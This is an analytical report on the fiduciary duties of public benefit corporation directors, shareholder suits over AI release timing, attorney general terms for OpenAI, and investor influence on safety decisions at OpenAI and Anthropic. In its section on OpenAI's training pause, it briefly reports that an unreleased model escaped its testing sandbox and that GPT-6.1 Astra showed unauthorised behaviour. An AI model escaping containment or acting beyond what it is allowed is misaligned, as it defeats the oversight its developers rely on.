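Law firms differ on what the ruling requires directors to inform themselves about. Morrison Foerster (2026) suggests that directors could defend a decision by showing that they had considered any one of the three interests. On that reading, a board could study a model's revenue closely, ignore its dangers and still count as informed. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to inform themselves about each interest. This is safer because a later court could confine Cook's remark to complaints like MPower's, which mentioned only price. The Delaware Supreme Court could also overrule him, since Chancery is a trial court.

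### What the ruling means for investors

Under the decision, an investor may face less legal risk when it imposes a harsh funding condition on a PBC than on an ordinary company, provided independent directors approve the terms. An ordinary Delaware corporation's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not outsiders who knowingly helped them. PBC directors who meet the section 365(b) test have committed no breach, so outsiders can't be liable for helping them commit one. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) points out that this can defeat claims against the other party to a deal.

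The ruling also weakens an investor's demand for the best price in a sale of the company. When an ordinary corporation sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook concluded that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would conflict with the balancing that section 365 requires. Anthropic's directors could therefore turn down a higher bid from a buyer who rejected its mission. Morrison Foerster calls this feature of PBCs a "sweet pill", a play on the "poison pill" that companies use against hostile bids. Cook suggested that courts might still examine a sale of control more closely than an everyday decision.

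### Procedure and access to records

Shareholders would have to bring most complaints about a release as derivative suits, on the company's behalf, because any financial harm falls on the company first. Section 367 leaves the usual rules for such suits in place. Plaintiffs must have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so an advocacy group could not wait for a bad decision and then buy its $2 million of shares. Plaintiffs must also generally keep their stock until the case ends.

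Shareholders must also ask the board to bring the claim, or show that at least half the directors could not consider that request impartially. Partiality is harder to show at Anthropic because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role in choosing the board. Section 365(b) makes it harder still, because directors who face little risk of liability have little reason to protect themselves.

Evidence is another obstacle. The MPower plaintiffs argued that nothing in the record showed any balancing, but Cook held it against them that they had never used section 220, which lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose. Section 220 has no 2 percent threshold, so a shareholder with too little stock to challenge a decision could still investigate it.

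Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. Shareholders can now generally obtain formal records, such as board minutes and the papers given to directors, but not emails. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in those minutes that they considered all three interests they must balance. The minutes a shareholder obtains are therefore likely to have been written partly with a lawsuit in mind.

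PBCs must also send their shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well they have promoted their public benefit. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress and facts about the results. The board chooses the standards, and the law does not require the company to publish the statement. The statement could still help a plaintiff if, for example, the board had promised to complete certain tests before every release and then skipped them.

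The 2025 legislation also made deals involving a conflict of interest harder to challenge. Under the amended section 144, courts cannot block such a deal or award damages over it if disinterested directors or shareholders approved it in the required way. Simmerman and colleagues note that the Delaware Supreme Court has upheld the change. The protection depends on following the required steps, and in a case about the food company Whole Earth Brands, Vice Chancellor Will found that the transaction had not fully followed them.

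This change would matter more in a challenge to a cloud contract or share sale than in a dispute about a release date. It also partly offsets the effect of a listing, which lets more people sue. Under section 144, a director of a listed company who meets the stock exchange's independence test is now strongly presumed to be disinterested, which gives some directors a better defence.

### What a successful plaintiff could win

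Directors are unlikely to have to pay damages, because many Delaware charters excuse them from paying unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a director's failure to balance the required interests is neither disloyalty nor bad faith for this purpose if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Any money from a derivative suit would go to the company, so the plaintiffs would benefit only through the value of their shares.

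A court order is more plausible. A judge might declare that the directors had breached their duty, or require them to decide again with the information they had ignored. A judge is unlikely to choose a release date or decide which safety tests were sufficient, because the law leaves the balancing of interests to the board. The plaintiffs might get more from a settlement, which could include a new board committee or fuller reports on testing.

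Even if shareholders won a court order, it could come too late. The MPower plaintiffs sued on 6 August 2025. Two weeks later, the court refused to speed up the case, and it dismissed the case almost a year after it began. A frontier AI company might release a model and replace it in that time.

### A suit over a delay that cost too much

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in January, but its testers find that the model sometimes helps users break into computer networks. The board postpones the release until July, at an expected cost of $1 billion in profit. A hedge fund that has owned $50 million of Anthropic stock since the listing sues, arguing that two months of extra work would have been enough.

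The fund meets the ownership threshold, and it held its shares when the board decided. But the directors had read the test results and an estimate of the cost, and none of them gained personally from the delay. Anthropic also received something for its $1 billion, since the extra testing reduced the risk of harm to the public and of lawsuits against the company. In effect, the fund is arguing that the board should have put more weight on profit, and section 365 leaves that judgement to the directors.

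The fund would also struggle to claim that the delay surprised it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of Anthropic's systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe. The promise does not decide the legal question, but it would help directors show that the delay followed a known policy.

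The fund would have a much stronger case if several directors who voted for the delay had large investments in a competitor. Their decision would not be disinterested, so section 365(b) would not protect them.

### A suit over a delay that ended too soon

Suppose the board ends the same delay in March, four months early, because a competitor has released a similar model. A pension fund with $50 million of stock sues, arguing that the directors gave too little weight to the public.

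If the directors read the testers' warnings and concluded that new safeguards were adequate, the pension fund would lose for the same reason as the hedge fund. Anthropic's stated benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, is broad enough to support either decision. The directors could argue that a prompt release gives people a safer product than the competitor's and funds more safety research.

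They could also point to the prospectus, which thezvi takes to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. The pension fund would quote Amodei's promise in reply. The legal test concerns how the board made this particular decision, so a court would not need to decide which statement better describes Anthropic.

The fund's case would be strongest if managers had kept the warnings from the board and the directors had never asked for the test results, which could amount to gross negligence. Anthropic might still cite the MPower ruling and argue that, because the directors had studied the model's likely sales, the fund could not show they were uninformed about all three interests. No court has decided this question, but a judge might well reject the argument because it would let a board ignore the public benefit entirely.

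Both funds face the same legal test. The hedge fund can avoid further losses from the company's caution by selling its shares, but the pension fund's members would remain exposed to the model's effects even if the fund sold.

### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

State attorneys general can act for the public without owning any shares. Their authority over OpenAI comes from its nonprofit parent, and they used it to set terms for the October 2025 restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, gives the most detailed account of those terms. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar commitments the next day.

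OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. This is much stricter than the ordinary PBC duty, under which directors always weigh profit too.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release. OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The other members can sit on both boards, so the same people could approve a product as PBC directors and review its safety for the nonprofit.

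The nonprofit must consent to a sale, a change of mission, or any new class of stock that votes on directors, so an investor cannot get a vote on the PBC's board by bargaining with the PBC alone. The nonprofit holds these powers through its Class N stock, which its own board can decide to give up. The Class N stock that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, by contrast, is nonvoting.

The safety rule would change both hypothetical suits if they concerned OpenAI. An investor who complained that a safety delay cost too much would be asking the directors to weigh a cost that their charter forbids them to consider. The investor might reply that the rule is invalid because section 365 requires balancing and has no exception for safety. The memorandum relies instead on section 141(a), a general provision that allows a charter to alter the board's powers.

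A shareholder who thought OpenAI had neglected safety could argue that the directors had broken the charter, rather than that they had balanced competing interests badly. If a court agreed, section 365(b) might not protect the directors, and the 2 percent threshold might not apply. Both sides would probably also argue over what counts as a safety issue, since the memorandum doesn't define the term and many delays also have commercial reasons.

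### Delaware and California compared

The two attorneys general obtained much the same rules for OpenAI's board but different means of checking on them.

**The attorneys general's powers over OpenAI**

| | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits | Supervises charities that operate or hold assets in California |
| Form of the terms | Conditions for a statement of no objection | Signed agreement that ends only if both sides consent |
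| Warning of changes | Advance notice of significant governance changes | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to specified changes |
| Regular information | None listed in the announcement | Meetings with PBC executives every quarter and with nonprofit directors twice a year |
| Where disputes go | Not stated in the announcement | Superior Court in San Francisco |

Delaware's claim to represent the public is unusually broad. Its Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity" because that is who OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit.

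California has better tools for noticing a problem early. OpenAI must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before control of the company changes, the PBC's mission changes, the nonprofit loses its power to appoint directors, or either entity moves its headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more frequent and more public than Delaware's PBC law requires.

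If the attorney general objected to a change, the notice would give him 21 days to persuade OpenAI or go to court, but it does not give California a veto. The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its terms, and it does not require OpenAI to give notice before releasing a model. For releases, California depends on the safety committee to use its powers and on what OpenAI's executives disclose at their meetings.

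Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so neither attorney general had the same chance to set terms for its listing. Its trustees can replace most of the directors without going to court, so their power matters far more than a shareholder suit if the board neglects the mission.

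## Looking for investor influence on safety, release and use

A shareholder lawsuit over a rushed release usually starts after people have begun using the model. An investor with real influence would act while the company was still deciding. Evidence of influence over a particular decision includes whether an investor had a right to intervene, whether it tried to, and whether that changed the result. The table covers five decisions about capable systems and one about whose money to accept.

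**Investors and decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic**

| Decision | Did an investor have a right to intervene? | Did one try to? | Did that change the result? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Yes, Microsoft took part in safety reviews | Microsoft ran the test before the review | Yes, users got the model earlier | Good: court testimony and a press investigation |
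| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | None known | None known | Unknown | Poor: public accounts give OpenAI's reasons only |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None known | None known | Unknown | Poor, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's delay of its next training run, autumn 2026 | None known | None known | Unknown | Poor: mainly a share price that moved afterwards |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, early 2026 | None known | Yes, some urged a settlement | Apparently not | Fair: several reports, many from unnamed sources |
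| Anthropic's search for Gulf capital, 2025 | None known | None known | The prospect of money did, without a known request | Fair: a leaked message from the chief executive |

### The joint safety board and the test in India

For the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. The board was supposed to review any model that reached a threshold before the model's first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably included use in a Microsoft product. The review was partly meant to discover what the model could do. The board had already reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

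No other investor in OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed such a clear formal role in release decisions. It is unclear how the safety board settled disagreements, or whether Microsoft could stop a release on its own. Altman told senators in written evidence in 2023 that Microsoft "has no board seat and does not control OpenAI" (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*). Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board of directors, but it already had some say over use through the safety board.

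According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in the lawsuit that Microsoft offered a version of GPT-4 to users in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites a New Yorker investigation that dates the test to 2022, months before GPT-4's public release. The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

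The testimony is good evidence that the test came before the review. The claim that OpenAI objected depends on The New Yorker's reporting, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Although Campbell did not think this model was very dangerous, she worried about the example it set, because OpenAI needed people to follow safety procedures reliably before its models became more powerful.

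In India, Microsoft released the model itself, whereas the usual worry is that an investor will push an AI company to release a model too soon. Microsoft could release it because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and a search engine to put it in. SoftBank had neither, so it could not have done the same however many shares it owned. The joint board apparently had no way to stop a company that already had the model from using it.

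OpenAI's managers may have tried to avoid board review too. According to AI Directory, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her the legal team had decided a new model did not need the board's review. If she was right, a manager tried to skip a safety check with no known pressure from an investor. A skipped review is therefore weak evidence of investor influence unless something else connects an investor to it.

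### OpenAI's training pause and shelved release

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed its training by stopping reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the slowdown to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.

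OpenAI went further on 28 September and halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

No investor appears to have publicly objected to either decision, supported it or claimed advance notice of it. Large investors normally raise such matters in private, however, so this does not show that they were uninvolved or uninformed. Microsoft had a right to place employees inside OpenAI, so it could have known about the pause before the public did.

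The payment terms give a better reason to doubt that investors had much leverage over these decisions. Amazon had already paid in full, and SoftBank owed its last $10 billion in October whether or not a model was late. Nvidia's payment schedule is unknown, so it might have had more leverage.

New investors had leverage because OpenAI was trying to raise another $30 billion when it shelved the model. If OpenAI wanted to impress them with its newest product, it had a reason to release it. But an accident might have alarmed them more than a delay, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI ignored them.

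On 12 September, Altman said that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. This is weaker evidence of a link between safety and investors than it looks, because OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready to list until 2027, and Anthropic, its main competitor, was about to list.

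### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay, since its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. They may have approved of the caution, or they may have seen a model too powerful to release as a sign of how far ahead Anthropic was.

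On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions and values. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

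One investor, Brad Gerstner, publicly supported Anthropic when Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September. Gerstner's firm, Altimeter Capital, had co-led Anthropic's latest private funding round. "Anthropic will IPO. The market knows how to price risk," he wrote on X. He was replying to doubts about the listing, so the post is not evidence that he had a part in the decision to slow down or knew about it beforehand.

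Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November. The rise may reflect approval, but there were other reasons to buy. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the stock. Nolan also describes rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, and some investors may have believed them.

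Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay, reporting in its October prospectus that it had recently postponed the training run by more than a month. Anyone who bought shares in the listing could have known this, and the price should already have reflected much of the delay's expected cost.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the best-documented case of investors trying to influence how customers may use a frontier model. In 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), Anthropic insisted on "hard limits" around fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

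Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he said would force every government contractor to stop using its technology. Anthropic disputed his authority to do this outside defence contracts. The contract was worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the designation could have been far more damaging, because businesses provided about 80 percent of revenue and some would not want to risk their government work.

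Investors responded quickly to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) cites seven people who said investors had expressed support for Anthropic in talks with its executives but wanted a solution. Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

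Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised defence officials, which one person called "an ego and diplomacy problem". The complaint was about how Anthropic negotiated, and Reuters does not report that any investor asked it to give up either limit. Some investors even thought Amodei could not be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and the customers who had chosen Anthropic for its position.

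Investors also disagreed among themselves. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap said he "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought that Anthropic had done the right thing and would have done so even if it lost money. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors besides its largest ones, so we can't infer from six interviews what most of them wanted.

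The largest investors were more cautious in public. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. This could have put pressure on Anthropic by showing Hegseth that the company's most important backer would not defend it. However, one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked its backers to stay silent. A trade group that included Amazon and Nvidia did object to the threatened designation, in a letter that did not name Anthropic.

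The investors did not get the settlement they wanted. The department confirmed the designation in early March, and Anthropic did not drop either limit to avoid it. In August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to an order listed by AllMind.

Investors may have had a small effect on Amodei's manner. On 5 March he apologised "for the tone" of a leaked memo to staff in which he had attacked Altman's public statements (Fortune, 2026). A day earlier, Reuters had described investors' frustration with his diplomacy. But Amodei explained that he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements, and he could have regretted it without pressure from investors.

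Anthropic had good reasons not to fear its investors in this dispute. It had just raised $30 billion, so investors had little money left to withhold. It also depended on employees who supported the limits, much as OpenAI's board depended on the company's staff in November 2023. Anthropic did not give way even to the Defense Department, which could threaten its sales directly.

### The decision to seek Gulf capital

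In 2025 Anthropic decided to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI comes into the world. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he acknowledged, in an internal message obtained by WIRED, that taking the money would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on."

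Amodei's leaked message to staff is better evidence of his reasons than a press release would be, because in it he admitted something uncomfortable. He called the effect "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it." The message shows that a need for capital outweighed a principle he had stated publicly. There is no sign that either Gulf state had to ask him to abandon that principle.

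The decision concerned who could profit from Anthropic, so it gave the new investors no say over how anyone uses Claude. They could gain some influence later if Anthropic hoped for more of their money. Suppose a state fund has invested $1 billion and might invest another $5 billion next year. Anthropic would have a reason to hesitate before refusing Claude to that state's police, even if the fund never mentioned the subject, because refusing could lose it the second investment. That reason would have been weaker by mid-2026, when Anthropic had large cash reserves.

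### How a company can follow investors without hearing from them

A company can change its decisions because it expects to need investors' approval later. Its managers might release a model before a funding round, or avoid a public warning that could lower its share price. No investor would have to make a threat or even know about the decision. This influence leaves very little evidence because there is no contract term or conversation to report.

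A company might take investors' likely reaction to a delay more seriously than its customers', because more money could be at stake. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay reduced sales by 10 percent during those six weeks, it would cost about $0.8 billion. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion before the banks bought extra shares, so if the same delay had made investors pay 10 percent less, it would have cost about $8 billion. Both percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a company may be especially sensitive to a delay just before it raises money.

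In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse, which supports the idea that companies feel commercial pressure. He also writes that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". Because he is Anthropic's chief executive, this claim about its motives needs evidence from the company's actions.

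Anticipating investors' concerns can also make a company act more cautiously, or at least appear to, because investors may worry about lawsuits, new regulation or a public disaster. Some people suspect that AI companies use warnings about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the September warnings could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the listings, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

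### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that accept fewer limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes this passage and reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of revenue in a recent quarter. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic also described safety work as resource-intensive, with an uncertain return.

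These warnings give Anthropic some protection if safety measures slow the company and disappoint investors, because investors who were warned will find it harder to claim that Anthropic misled them. The warnings also make it easier for managers to choose a delay, since investors already know that one is possible. But companies list many unlikely events in a prospectus, and a warning does not commit Anthropic to accept the delay it describes.

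Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic gave investors reasons to expect it to move quickly. thezvi reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build more capable AI, and says Anthropic claimed it would lose to competitors if it didn't. He expects Anthropic to act alone in letting in outside evaluators, but not in slowing down.

The six-week delay is a small exception to that reading, since Anthropic postponed its training run without waiting for anyone else. In November Amodei proposed that every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. On its own, Anthropic committed only to a 14-day trial, less than a quarter of the proposed wait.

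That difference is some evidence of the influence of competition, but little evidence of the influence of investors. A company that waits alone can fall behind, whereas a rule for the whole industry leaves its position unchanged. Managers would want to avoid falling behind even if they owned the whole company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

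Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown. It explained that the call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. This position is coherent and also convenient for a company about to sell shares, because it let Anthropic keep releasing the products that earned its revenue.

### Telling anticipation from management's own preference

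Anthropic's managers may have released Opus 5.5 on schedule because they thought it was safe or because they expected investors to want the sales. The release is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires a decision that managers would make differently under each.

Decisions made during fundraising are a useful test of investor influence. If managers hurry to please future investors, they should be least willing to slow down just before a share sale. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, when doing so could have lowered the price of the listing, and AI shares fell sharply afterwards. Anthropic had also postponed its training run before it sold its shares. Both actions count against the simplest version of anticipation, in which investors only want speed. They are weaker evidence against Hall's suspicion, because a company that used caution to impress investors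 would do so just before a share sale.

A sacrifice that investors can't see would help to answer that suspicion. An undisclosed delay does little to impress investors, but managers who care about safety would sometimes accept one anyway. The training delay is hard to use as evidence of this kind because Anthropic disclosed it. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will judge when its safeguards are good enough.

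It also helps to distinguish decisions that reduce revenue soon from those that reduce it later. Postponing a training run doesn't reduce this quarter's sales, since customers keep buying existing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so it was protecting its current business while postponing future business. One would expect this from managers who were thinking about the listing. The four-month wait before the release of Mythos suggests the opposite, because Anthropic held back a finished product that it could have sold.

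A change in how much money a company needs could provide a clearer test of investor influence. Anthropic raised a record sum in its November listing, and its founders can outvote its public shareholders. If the need to attract capital had been making it move faster than its managers wanted, it should now become more cautious. Its decision in January on whether to extend the training delay will be an early indication. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it still needs to raise money. If it released GPT-6.1 Astra just as its cash ran low, with no better safeguards than in September, financial pressure would be a likely explanation.

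Even then, other groups could have changed the decision. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the November announcement, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Losing researchers gives a company a reason to slow down even without pressure from shareholders. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, a sacrifice that would appeal to worried staff as much as to a cautious investor.

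Investor influence is also hard to identify because managers own shares themselves. Anthropic's founders, for example, lose money when the share price falls, even if they don't care what other shareholders think. A founder who released a model early to protect that price would be acting on a personal preference that happened to match investors' interests.

Internal documents written before a decision would be the best evidence. They could show whether managers discussed the next funding round when they chose a release date, and whether they changed the date after their bankers estimated the effect on the share price. Musk's lawsuit made such records about OpenAI's 2023 crisis public, but none have yet been released about the pauses and delays of 2026.
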